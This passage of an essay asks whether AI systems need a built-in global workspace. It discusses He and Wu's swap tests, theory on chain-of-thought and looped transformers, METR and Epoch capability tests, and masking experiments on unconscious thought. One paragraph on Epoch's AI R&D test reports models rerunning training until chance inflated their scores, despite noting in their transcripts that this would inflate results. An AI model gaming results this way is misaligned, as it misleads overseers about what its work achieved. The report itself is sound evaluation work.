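High scores don't show what a workspace is doing, and neither does failure when the workspace is removed. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) explains why with an example. One module stores who holds each object, and another stores where each person is. Asked "Where is the football?", the first module might send the name "Jeff" through the workspace so that the second can look up where Jeff is. The paper calls this recombination, and it is what global workspace theory describes. But if the first module can work out the answer itself, it might send the room instead, and the second would only pass it on. The paper calls this relay. In both cases, the system answers correctly and fails without the workspace.

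He and Wu built a small language model, with 6.9 million parameters, in which they could tell the two apart. Two of its four modules can read facts, one about who holds what and the other about who is where. The modules can exchange information only through the workspace, and the output can't read the workspace directly. For each word of an answer, the modules go through four rounds of looking things up, writing to the workspace and receiving the broadcast. They trained four such models on final answers alone, without specifying what the modules should send, and then ran four tests.

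Setting the whole broadcast to zero cut accuracy on questions that need both kinds of fact from 98% to between 21% and 27%, but barely changed accuracy on questions that need only one fact. The second module's own facts would have been enough to guess about half of the two-fact answers, so the models relied on the workspace more than they had to.

To test whether the receiving module uses the content of a message, He and Wu ran the model on one story but replaced the first module's message with the one it had sent for another. In the first story, Bill is in the hospital and Jeff is in the room, holding the football. In the second, Bill is holding it in the kitchen. If the receiver ignores the replaced message, it still answers "room". If it only relays an answer contained in the message, it says "kitchen". If it combines the name in the message, Bill, with its own facts from the first story,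 it says "hospital", which is wrong for both stories. Across 2,048 such cases, the models gave the combined answer 97.2% of the time, compared with 0.4% without the swap.

The message works by changing what the receiver looks up in its memory. With the swapped message still in place, He and Wu restored the receiver's original memory queries, and the original output came back in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. They then did the reverse, keeping the original message and changing only the queries, and got the same output as with the swapped message in 2,047 cases.

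One test examined whether several receivers can use the same message. In the version trained for this test, one module sends to three others, which hold information about people's locations, colours and access rights. Swapping a single message made all three give the correct combined answer in 84% of cases, up from 3%.

They also checked the second test on small networks they had built either to relay or to recombine. The test correctly identified which of the two a network was built to do in all 4,096 cases.

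Other trained models did not need the broadcast. In one design, a single module could read all the facts, and the output could read the workspace directly. Two models of this kind answered all 8,192 test questions correctly. They had specialised modules, competition for a small workspace and a broadcast to every module, so they would pass a checklist of workspace features. Yet setting the broadcast to zero, or replacing it with one from another question, changed none of 2,048 answers. The one module that could read the facts did all the looking up by itself. Hiding the workspace from the output made 405 answers wrong, so the models did use it, but to hold output rather than to share information between modules.

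He and Wu also trained two models with the same architecture on different data. For one, they scrambled the second module's facts during training, so that only the first module could work out the answer. Both models got at least 511 of 512 questions right, and both failed without the workspace. The model trained on scrambled facts relayed in 511 of 512 cases, and the other recombined in all 512. Scrambling the facts in a quarter of the training examples was enough to make other models relay most of the time. So building a workspace into a network doesn't determine how the network will use it.

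Removing a workspace can also make it seem less important than it is. In two models with a second route between the modules, setting the workspace to zero reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. But swapping a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the combined answer, so the models were using the workspace even though they could mostly manage without it.

Phua's experiment passes only the first of these tests. Goyal and colleagues' comparisons show that a workspace can improve results, but they don't show what passes through it. A small model with similar slots did recombine when He and Wu tested it.

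The protocol doesn't show that a workspace is better than the alternatives. When He and Wu replaced the learned competition with a fixed, equal share of the broadcast for every module, the models still recombined and answered almost as many questions correctly. Models whose modules sent each other direct messages did too. For these simple questions, the modules need some way to communicate, but it doesn't have to involve competition or broadcast.

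### What would justify the cost in a frontier model

He and Wu also tried the second and third tests on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with no designed workspace. The model writes a name and later looks up a code for that name in a table. Swapping the internal representation of the name raised the number of combined answers from 12 to 71 out of 128. So researchers can run these tests on an ordinary transformer if they know where it stores the information and where it reads it. He and Wu suggest inserting a workspace between parts of a pretrained model as the next step. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* mentions a 2026 design, the Global Key-Value Workspace, that builds one into pretrained language models.

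A convincing test at the scale of today's leading models would compare two versions of the same model, one with a workspace and one without, trained on the same data with the same total computation. Both should be allowed to use written reasoning, because the ordinary model can already chain steps that way. The most important tasks would require combinations of skills that did not appear together in training, since a workspace is supposed to help with those.

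If the workspace version did better, researchers could test three more versions to find out why. The first would have a much wider channel, and if it did equally well, narrowness wouldn't be the reason. The second would replace the broadcast with direct messages of the same total size, and the third would use the extra parameters and computation for ordinary layers. The swap test from He and Wu could then check that the modules combine what they receive. Researchers would also have to repeat the comparison at several model sizes, because an advantage that shrinks as models grow would be little use in the largest ones.

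A workspace might be worth having even if it didn't improve performance. He and Wu point out that when modules can communicate only through one channel, researchers can work out what information each module could have received. That would make a large model easier to inspect, but only if the same information couldn't travel by other routes, and closing those routes could make the model less capable.

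Otherwise, the fairest measure is how much computation the workspace saves. Suppose it adds 5% to the computation used in training. The workspace is worth adding if the ordinary model would need more than 5% extra training to do equally well on the new combinations. If the ordinary model would need only 3% more, the developer should train it for longer instead, even if the workspace passes all of He and Wu's tests.

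## The case that AI systems need no built-in workspace

An ordinary transformer that writes out its reasoning may already have what engineers hope to get from a workspace. It can work through a hard problem in stages, and each stage can use the results of all the earlier ones. On this view, a developer who wants more flexible thought should train the model to reason for longer, and need not add a special channel with a few slots.

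The human bottleneck could be specific to brains. Neurons are slow, a module's activity fades within seconds unless something sustains it, and a person has only one brain. If people do demanding tasks one at a time because the tasks share representations, as Musslick and Cohen think, a developer can avoid the problem by running two copies of a model.

Deliberate thought is narrow, because people can hold very little in mind at once, and serial, because each step waits for the result of the last. Biology may well account for the narrowness of this bottleneck, but the serial order is harder to dismiss as a biological limit, because some problems seem to require step-by-step work from any system that solves them.

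### Tracking five cups

Suppose five cups, marked A to E, stand in a row, and someone swaps two of them twenty times. Where does each cup end up? A model that writes out its reasoning can write the new row after every swap. The first three lines might be:

| Positions swapped | Row afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | D B C A E |
| 2 and 5 | D E C A B |
| 4 and 5 | D E C B A |

Each swap takes one line, and that line depends only on the previous line and the swap, so the work per token stays small.

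Without written steps, the model must start its answer in the first pass after reading the question. If each layer followed one swap, a model with 60 layers could handle 20 swaps but not 200. The model could instead combine all the swaps in pairs at the same time, since any two in a row amount to a single rearrangement, and then pair up the results. Twenty swaps would take five rounds, becoming ten rearrangements, then five, three, two and one. A thousand swaps would take only ten rounds, so in principle 60 layers are more than enough.

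Transformers don't necessarily learn this method in training. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on a harder version of the task, in which each move could rearrange all five items. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly around 20%, no better than guessing among five positions. With written steps, even networks with few layers learned the task.

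Written steps also give a network more to learn from, because the training examples include the intermediate answers. To check whether this explained the gain, Li and colleagues trained other networks to predict the same intermediate answers without being able to read them back. These networks still did much worse on problems that are hard to do in parallel, so most of the gain on those problems comes from using each result in the next step. Extra tokens alone don't help much. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues discuss, a model that wrote a row of dots before answering did no better than one that answered immediately.

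### How much each written step adds

Theorists compare transformers with circuits made of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output, which is the number of steps that must happen in order. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that stays fixed as the input gets longer and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰.

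Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how this changes with the number of written steps. For an input of *n* tokens, they found:

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most slightly more |
| About *n* | Any task that means updating one of a fixed number of states, such as tracking the cups |
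| Up to some power of *n* | Exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A transformer that writes *t* steps can do anything that a Turing machine, a simple serial computer, does in *t* steps. It cannot do anything that requires much more than *t*² + *n*² steps on such a machine, where *n* is the number of input tokens. With 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 written steps, the transformer can therefore do at least what the machine does in 1,000 steps, and at most what it does in roughly two million.

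Li and colleagues proved a similar result by showing how a transformer could imitate any circuit, one gate per written step. At each step, attention fetches the gate's two inputs, the layer's small network computes the gate's output, and the model writes it down for later steps to use. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) notes that two layers are enough for this if the model can write enough steps.

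Their proof also explains why a very short chain adds so little. If the model wrote only ten tokens, each a 0 or a 1, there would be 1,024 possible texts. A circuit could try them all at once and keep the consistent one, without working through the steps in order. With 1,000 tokens, there would be far too many texts to try.

All these theorems show that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also rely on a slightly idealised transformer, and they warn that "some power of *n*" can be a great many passes through a large model. If a problem needs *n*² steps, an input of 1,000 tokens takes a million steps.

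### Problems that extra processors can't speed up

The cups are an awkward example of serial thought because the pairing method does nearly all the computation in parallel. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) call a problem inherently serial only if no circuit of reasonable size can solve it with a depth that grows much more slowly than the input. By this stricter definition, tracking the cups is a parallel problem, although Li and colleagues call it inherently serial.

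Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with Sudoku. Many easy puzzles can take as much computation in total as one hard puzzle. Extra processors speed up the easy ones because a solver can fill in many blanks independently, whereas each blank in the hard one depends on others.

A clearer example is Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that all update at once, each according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There is no known general way to find a cell's colour a thousand steps later without working through the steps more or less in order. Liu and colleagues argue that predicting how colliding particles move, planning and answering mathematical questions are also serial in the general case, so models will need to take more steps in sequence as well as grow larger. But many particular cases have shortcuts, as they acknowledge, and an approximate answer is often good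 enough.

If they are right, machines, like people, need long chains of dependent steps to solve some problems. But the argument does not imply that a machine can work on only one chain at a time.

### Which assumptions still stand

The theorems about what written steps make possible are proved outright. The claims that transformers couldn't manage without them mostly depend on assumptions that nobody has proved:

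| Claim | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Without written steps, no transformer of fixed depth can track the cups for every number of swaps (Li and colleagues; Merrill and Sabharwal) | TC⁰ ≠ NC¹: some problems need a depth that grows with the logarithm of the input's length |
| About log *n* written steps are too few to find out whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets (Merrill and Sabharwal) | L ≠ NL: a computer with very little memory could solve more problems if it could always guess correctly |
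| Some problems that a serial computer solves quickly are inherently serial (Liu and colleagues) | TC ≠ P: parallel circuits of low depth can't solve everything that a serial computer can solve in polynomial time |

All three still appear to be open. The August survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the larger classes only as "believed to be significantly more powerful" than TC⁰.

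In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a related and widely used assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, every method for solving 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the research blog Computational Complexity, lists results about other hard problems that depended on the hypothesis. The claims in the table don't depend on it, because they concern problems that a serial computer can already solve in reasonable time. The refutation doesn't imply that low-depth circuits could solve those problems too, but it does leave less reason than a year ago to trust an assumption because it is widely believed.

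One version of the first claim needs no assumption. Real models store each number with a fixed number of bits, usually 16 or 32. Li and colleagues proved that a transformer of fixed depth with this limit can't determine whether a long enough string contains an odd or an even number of 1s. If each 1 means "swap the first two cups" and each 0 means "swap the third and fourth", cup A ends where it started only if the number of 1s is even. Such a transformer therefore can't track the cups through a long enough series of swaps either.

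The proved half matters more to the case against a built-in workspace. If TC⁰ turned out to equal NC¹, transformers could in principle do more in a single pass than theorists expect, and would need even less help.

### Reasoning in internal states

A model can also send a result from the top of the network back to the bottom without turning it into text. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, and each run starts from the previous run's output vectors, so the model reasons for longer without writing anything.

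*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews proofs about this, including one from *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) that a looped transformer can perform any deterministic computation that written reasoning can, using as many loops as written reasoning uses steps. When loops and steps are both limited to a logarithmic number, loops can do strictly more.

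Looping has the advantage in the cups example because each loop updates every position at once. A looped model could therefore use the pairing method to get through 1,000 swaps in about ten rounds. Ten written steps would not be enough, because each adds only one token.

Repetition doesn't always add computational power. Diffusion models generate a picture by removing noise over many successive steps. Liu and colleagues proved that if the network that does each step is limited to TC⁰, the whole process stays in TC⁰ however many steps it takes.

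But loops often make a network harder to train, according to Liu and colleagues, and people can't read the intermediate results as they can read text. Adding loops also builds in something that resembles one part of the neuronal workspace, the feedback that keeps a content active. The resemblance stops there, because a loop can pass back every vector in full, so nothing has to compete for a place.

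### Attention as memory

Dehaene and Naccache thought one job of the workspace was to keep information active after its source had gone. A transformer hardly needs help with this, because at every step attention can reach the stored states of all earlier positions in the text it is processing. Li and colleagues use this in their proof, since a gate may need a result that the model wrote thousands of steps earlier. Merrill and Sabharwal show how a transformer can store a value under a numerical label and retrieve it by matching that label exactly.

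People have to choose what to keep in mind because they will lose the rest. A model can leave a result where it is and look it up when it becomes useful, so it lacks one of the reasons people have for a small working store.

Looking up an item gets harder as the record grows, though. Suppose the right position gets a matching score of 5 and every other position gets 0. Among 100 positions, the right one receives 60% of the attention. Among 10,000, it receives only 1.5%, and its score would have to rise to about 9.6 to restore the 60%. The model also has to produce a query that matches the right key, so it still faces Fodor's problem of finding what is relevant.

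A model that has just read the twenty swaps has a complete record of them and can attend to each one, but it may still not have computed where cup A is now. The written row of letters solves this because it sums up everything that matters about the swaps so far.

Liu and colleagues make a similar point about predicting video. A model that keeps track of where every object is and how it is moving can easily work out the next frame, but if it loses track of an object behind a wall, it has to replay the whole sequence of movements since it last saw the object. So a compact description of the current situation is useful even to a system that forgets nothing. The model can write this description in ordinary text, which has no fixed number of slots.

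### Deciding how long to reason

The length of the reasoning matters as much as the ability to write it down. If a token limit stops the model after ten of the twenty swaps, it has to guess the rest or work it out in one pass. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that language models learn both quick, shallow routines and slower, more general ones. When the limit is too low, a model falls back on the quick routines and gives unreliable answers.

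In a typical reasoning model, no separate supervisor decides when to stop. Ending the reasoning is one of the outputs the model can choose at any point, and training rewards it when the final answer is right. A developer can also set an upper limit, or subtract a little from the reward for every token. This amounts to a version of the expected value of control. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and every 1,000 tokens cost 0.02. With invented success rates, the scores would be:

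| Tokens written | Chance of a correct answer | Score | Score if a correct answer is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.40 | 4.00 |
| 2,000 | 85% | 0.81 | 8.46 |
| 20,000 | 95% | 0.55 | 9.10 |

The model doesn't need to calculate any of this, because training can teach it to write more when that tends to help. It can also adjust as it writes, since each new token depends on what it has already written. If a check fails at line 15, the failed check is in the text and makes further work more likely. The router that Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen built to add digits couldn't adjust this way because it had no access to the contents of its workspace.

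A model that learns from rewards should best judge how long to think on tasks where its trainers can check the answers, such as mathematics and coding. Choosing a research question is harder to score, so a model may get much less practice at recognising when it has thought about that choice for long enough.

### What models without a designed workspace can do

As far as outsiders know, the leading models are still transformers without a built-in workspace, though developers don't publish their full designs. The models' performance is the most direct evidence that they don't need one.

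METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's original plot, the time horizon doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November 2026 update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially. METR's own report on its latest tests, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that capabilities relevant to AI research and development are also getting harder to measure. Long software tasks usually involve planning, finding faults and dealing with unfamiliar code, three of the things that Norman and Shallice thought required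 deliberate control.

Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always make tasks harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each multiplication of task length, so correcting for this effect matters most for models whose horizons fell within that range.

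Models do worse when the work calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models at the research group Epoch AI on the group's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

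The best evidence on invention is also from Epoch. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which two models had to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access. The target was the gain from a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

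GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of that gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. At equal training time, it achieved 15%, and its method seemed to be copied from earlier work. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

Inventing a method means combining ideas in a way nobody has set up in advance, which a workspace is supposed to make possible. Someone who favours a workspace would therefore expect this result. But newer models that had probably seen the paper in training didn't match its results either. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the method, and Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several bad results. These models already had the idea and still fell short, which suggests that models struggle to carry out research as well as to come up with ideas. The comparison is also demanding, because the human method was a published success and many human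 attempts presumably fail.

Another detail of the test is harder to explain by a lack of shared information. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. They wrote in their transcripts that this would inflate the results, and that reasoning was available to every later step, but they did it anyway. Owen and Bye say it is unclear how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. In any of these cases, broadcasting the information more widely would not obviously have helped.

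The successes show that a designed workspace isn't necessary for long and difficult technical work. But none of these tests compares a model with and without a workspace, so we can't tell from them whether one would help with the tasks the models failed.

### Written reasoning is itself a slow mode

Supporters of workspace theory can reply that written reasoning shares many features with executive control. It is slow and serial, it uses extra computation, and it is most useful when no learned routine gives the answer at once. If a model does much better when it can reason this way, that is evidence that a slow, controlled mode is useful. The success of written reasoning would then be evidence only against the need for a special module.

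The written text has something like a bottleneck. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it contains thousands of numbers. The model must pick a single token, which every later pass can use. This is much like a broadcast, although attention also lets later positions read the earlier vectors directly.

I think this reply is right about the function, and that Li and colleagues' experiments support it most clearly. In those experiments, the same kind of network succeeded or failed depending on whether it could read its own steps.

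Someone who opposes a built-in workspace can accept that AI systems need a slow mode of processing and still argue that developers should leave the architecture alone, since training and plain text already provide that mode.

The reply doesn't settle what happens inside a single pass, where the model can't write anything down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that when researchers suppress a small set of a model's internal states, the model still writes fluently but has difficulty with complex reasoning that it doesn't write out.

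## Whether people can think flexibly without awareness: the experiments

Psychologists can show people something in a way that keeps them from noticing it, and then test whether it still affects what they do. But they can't suppress a chosen thought in someone's brain the way researchers can suppress internal states in a language model.

A hidden word often affects how people respond to a later one, as when a hidden "sour" speeds up the response to "lemon". The dispute is about more flexible thinking, such as following a new instruction or passing the result of one step to the next. Workspace theorists predict that people can't do this with information they are unaware of. The psychologist Ran Hassin disagrees, arguing that unconscious processes can perform every basic function that conscious ones can. *Definitely maybe* (2015) examines this "yes it can" principle.

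### Ways to hide a stimulus

The most common method is masking, in which a word or picture appears briefly and a meaningless pattern immediately replaces it. *Flexible serial processing in networks of spiking neurons* (Chateau-Laurent, 2020) describes an experiment in which words appeared for 29 milliseconds. People could usually read the words when a blank screen followed, but mostly failed even to detect them when a mask followed.

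Masking reliably hides a stimulus, but the stimulus has to be very brief. Binocular rivalry can hide an image for longer. Each eye sees a different picture and people notice only one at a time, though experimenters can't easily control when the other will become visible. Continuous flash suppression gives them more control by showing one eye a rapid series of patterns, which can hide an image shown to the other eye for a second or two.

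*Sustained invisibility through crowding and continuous flash suppression* (Faivre, Berthet and Kouider, 2014) compares two ways of keeping people unaware of an image. In crowding, similar shapes surround an image at the edge of vision, so people can't tell what it is, whereas under flash suppression they can't detect it at all. "Unaware" therefore means different things in different experiments.

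Experiments on blindsight don't need these tricks, because the patient can be shown a strong stimulus for as long as the experimenter likes. But such patients are rare, and their brains may have changed in other ways since the injury.

### Why it is hard to prove that people are unaware

Experimenters check awareness by asking people what they saw or by making them guess. Tal and Mudrik (2024) did both in *No Evidence for Unconscious Initiation and Following of Arithmetic Rules*. People rated how clearly they saw something on each trial, from 1 ("I didn't see anything") to 4 (a clear view), and later guessed which of two options had appeared.

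A cautious person may say she saw nothing even when she caught a glimpse. Asking people to guess avoids this problem, but it can overestimate awareness, because blindsight patients guess well about things they say they can't see.

A chance-level score on an awareness test is little evidence that people were unaware if the test is likely to miss awareness. *Regressive research* (Shanks, 2016) cites a pooled analysis of 67 visual search experiments, which found significant awareness even though no single experiment had. On average, each experiment had only about a one-in-five chance of detecting it.

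Shanks is mainly concerned with what happens when some participants turn out to be aware. Researchers often drop those people and analyse the rest, which seems sensible but creates a bias. To show how, he simulated 200 people using two equations:

performance = 100*S* + 30*e*₁

awareness = 0.3*S* + *e*₂

*S* is how much a person knows about the hidden stimulus, where 0 means no knowledge and the average is 1. The two *e* terms are independent random errors. Nobody in the simulation has separate unconscious knowledge, because the same *S* determines both scores.

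If performance is measured as a speed-up in milliseconds, the average is 101 overall and 64 among people who score zero or less on awareness. Most of these people have some awareness, but measurement error pushed their awareness scores down. Their performance scores contain different errors, so those scores stay closer to the average. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The size of the effect depends on the correlation between awareness scores and task performance. If the correlation is 0.7, a group whose awareness scores are one standard deviation below average has an expected performance 0.7 standard deviations below average. If the correlation is zero, the group should perform as well as everyone else, even if the awareness scores are random.

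Shanks found the same thing in real data. Forty people searched for a letter T among Ls and got faster when a layout repeated. When asked where the T had been in the repeated layouts, 14 scored at or below chance, so they seemed to have learned without awareness. But on the second half of the test, nine of the 14 did better and two did worse.

Selecting trials instead of people causes the same problem. Suppose people see half of the stimuli, and only the stimuli they see speed up their responses, by 100 milliseconds each. If they misreport a fifth of the seen trials and a fifth of the unseen ones, then a fifth of the trials they call "unseen" are ones they saw. Those "unseen" trials will show an average speed-up of 20 milliseconds, even though unseen stimuli have no effect.

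One remedy is to use one set of awareness questions to select unaware people and another set to check that they are unaware. A better one is to adjust the stimulus beforehand until nobody can see it. Selecting people afterward is still popular, however, according to *Kelley's Paradox and strength skewness in research on unconscious mental processes* (2024).

### Two steps in a row

Jérôme Sackur and Stanislas Dehaene tested the workspace prediction most directly in *The cognitive architecture for chaining of two mental operations* (2009). People saw a 2, 4, 6 or 8. In the single-step tasks, they named the digit, added or subtracted 2, or said whether it was larger or smaller than 5. In the chained tasks, they added or subtracted 2 and then compared the result with 5. To keep the results within the same four digits, 8 plus 2 counted as 2, and 2 minus 2 counted as 8.

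When a mask hid the digit, people still did better than chance at each single step, but they were at chance on the chained tasks.

Even with visible digits, the chain took 85 milliseconds longer than a simple comparison and produced 4.3% more errors, according to Chateau-Laurent's analysis, which differs somewhat from the published figures. People were slowest when the digit and the result fell on opposite sides of 5, which suggests that they began comparing the original digit before they had finished the sum.

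That detail changes how to read the result with hidden digits:

| Digit shown | After adding 2 | Correct answer | Answer if the person skips the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Smaller | Smaller |
| 4 | 6 | Larger | Smaller |
| 6 | 8 | Larger | Larger |
| 8 | 2 | Smaller | Larger |

Someone who skips the addition or subtraction is right exactly half the time, so a score at chance doesn't mean the hidden digit had no effect. Separate processes may each have responded to the digit without passing their results to the next, as workspace theory predicts.

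Another explanation is that the signal from a hidden digit is weak and fades a little at each step. Suppose it gets through on 20% of trials, and people guess on the rest. They will compare single digits with 60% accuracy. If a quarter of those signals fade out during the extra step, accuracy on the chain will be 57.5%, which researchers could easily mistake for chance in a small experiment.

### Instructions that nobody saw

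Sackur and Dehaene's participants knew what they had to do, and only the digit was hidden. In 2012, François Ric and Dominique Muller reported that people could also follow a hidden instruction. They flashed a masked word, the French for "add" or "represent", followed by a masked pair of digits such as 2 and 3. Participants then saw a visible character and said whether it was a number. They responded faster when it was the sum of the hidden digits, but only after the instruction to add.

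If this were right, people would have read an instruction without consciously seeing it, kept it in mind and applied it to digits they hadn't consciously seen either. But each condition had only 14 trials, and the awareness test was weak. Participants had to name the exact pair of digits out of 25 possibilities, so someone who had seen one digit could still fail. Nobody tested whether participants had seen the instruction.

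Tal and Mudrik repeated the experiment in English with three times as many trials. They set the contrast for each person so that the stimuli were as strong as possible without being visible. Of the 269 people they tested, 126 met all their criteria. These participants scored 50% when guessing the word and 50% when guessing the digits. The instruction made no difference to how quickly participants responded to the sum. The data were about seven times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one.

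The researchers had also excluded participants after the fact, but doing so tends to bias results toward false evidence of unconscious processing, and they found none. Rating visibility on every trial might have distracted participants from the task, so the researchers ran a second experiment with another 126 people, without the ratings or the contrast adjustment, and again found no effect.

Other studies suggest that a hidden stimulus can influence control if people have already prepared for it. In a 2007 experiment by Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham, a visible cue told people whether to judge a word's sound or its meaning. Just before it, a hidden cue called for either the same task or the other one. When the hidden cue called for the other task, people did worse at the task they were supposed to do. Simon van Gaal and his colleagues found that after people had learned to hold back a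 response when they saw a particular signal, a hidden version of that signal slowed their responses.

These results count against the strongest form of the workspace theory, according to which a stimulus outside awareness can't affect control at all. But as Tal and Mudrik point out, the hidden cues in such studies were nearly always simple symbols. People either had seen the cues consciously beforehand or were also shown a visible cue. So the hidden cue could favor one of the tasks people had already set up, which is much easier than setting up a new one.

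### Holding information across a gap

Workspace theorists also think people need awareness to keep information active after a stimulus has gone. Much of the evidence comes from eyeblink conditioning, in which people learn to blink at a sound that regularly comes before a puff of air to the eye. In delay conditioning, the sound is still playing when the puff arrives, while in trace conditioning a silent gap separates them.

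In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire compared delay and trace conditioning in people with amnesia and healthy volunteers. One sound, a tone or a burst of noise, came before the puff, and the other came alone. Afterwards, people answered 17 questions about the order of events, and those who got 12 or fewer right counted as unaware. Both aware and unaware people learned to blink at the right sound with delay conditioning, but only the aware people did with trace conditioning.

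Shanks objects that selecting people by their awareness scores after the fact could produce this pattern. Awareness and learning were almost uncorrelated in delay conditioning, so people with low awareness scores would be expected to learn about as much as everyone else. In trace conditioning, the correlation was about 0.7, so people with low scores would be expected to learn much less. He admits that this doesn't explain why the correlations were so different.

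His objection weakens the claim that delay conditioning is unconscious more than it weakens the claim that trace conditioning needs awareness. The strong correlation between awareness and learning in trace conditioning may well be real. But people answered the questions after the learning, so they may have noticed the pattern because they had started to blink at the right moment. Attentive people may also have been better at both noticing and learning.

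Dehaene and Naccache still regard trace conditioning as a good test of conscious access, in animals as well as people. Animals pose a further difficulty because they can't report what they are aware of. If researchers infer an animal's awareness from its learning across the gap, they can't also use that learning as evidence that awareness was necessary.

In 2011, David Soto and his colleagues reported evidence against the workspace prediction. People saw a masked pattern of stripes and had to compare its tilt with that of a visible pattern a few seconds later. They did better than chance even on trials where they said they had not seen the first pattern. But this method relies on people's reports to identify the unseen trials, so they may have glimpsed the pattern on some of them. They could also have made a conscious guess about the tilt straight away and remembered the guess, in which case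 the information they held over the delay was conscious even if the stimulus wasn't.

### Resisting the obvious answer

Exclusion tasks avoid part of the difficulty of proving unawareness because they set automatic and deliberate responses against each other. If people in Jacoby's word-completion task are told to avoid a word but still give it more often than they would by chance, the word must have affected them, and they must have failed to use it as instructed. This evidence is a positive effect, so it doesn't depend on showing that people scored at chance.

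In 2008, Navindra Persaud and Alan Cowey used a version of the task that is less open to Rosenthal's reply that people can't avoid a word they don't know they have seen. They asked a patient with blindsight to name the location where a target had *not* appeared. He could do this in his healthy visual field, but in his blind field he tended to name the location where the target had appeared. He knew he had to avoid the target's location, and his brain had information about where it was, but he couldn't use that information to follow the instruction.

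This is some of the clearest evidence that information can guide a direct response without being available for use in a new rule. But it comes from a single patient who had lived with his injury for decades.

### Subtraction outside awareness

Sklar, Levy and colleagues (2012), with Hassin as senior author, made the boldest claim on the other side in *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously*. They used flash suppression to hide problems such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" for about two seconds. People then read a visible number aloud, and were slightly faster if it was the correct answer. This happened with subtractions but not with additions, which are easier.

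Shanks reanalysed one of these experiments, in which Sklar and colleagues checked awareness by asking people whether the first digit of each sum was odd or even. Of the 42 people, 34 scored above 50%. Sklar and colleagues dropped 25 people, either because their scores were clearly above chance or because they said they had seen the sums. The remaining 17 were 15 milliseconds faster when the number was the correct answer to the sum. Given the correlation between awareness scores and this speed advantage, regression to the mean alone would predict an effect just inside the margin of error around that result.

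Shanks calls the finding "a statistical inevitability", but his analysis doesn't support a claim that strong. The 17 people showed slightly more priming than the full group, whereas his model predicts slightly less. The experiment was too small to tell the two explanations apart, because both that difference and the agreement with his model could easily be due to chance.

Other features of the data are more damaging. When people really process a number, it usually speeds up their response to nearby numbers more than to distant ones, but there was no sign of this here. No one could reliably tell from a response time whether the number had been correct, either. The best simple rule for guessing this was right on 53% of trials.

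Attempts to replicate the result did not strengthen the evidence for it. A study of 94 people at first seemed to find unconscious addition but not subtraction, the reverse of the original pattern. That effect came from a coding error, and the corrected analysis found neither. Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017) reported the paper's retraction and quoted the researcher Pieter Moors as concluding that "no strong evidence exists for unconscious arithmetic" of the kind originally reported. The replicators later published a new version, *A direct replication*, which critics also disputed.

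### Looking for the workspace in the brain

Most of these experiments test what people can do without awareness. Others look for the brain activity that workspace theory predicts when people are aware of something. In 2013, *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* noted that researchers had not agreed on which brain states reliably indicate conscious processing.

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. Supporters of the two theories agreed in advance on what would count as success or failure, and neutral teams collected and analysed the data. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's power to influence itself as a whole, and is located mainly towards the back of the cortex. Workspace theory gives the prefrontal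 cortex a central role.

The teams recorded brain activity from 256 people using scanners, magnetic sensors and, in 34 patients with epilepsy, electrodes inside the skull. Everyone saw faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few specific targets.

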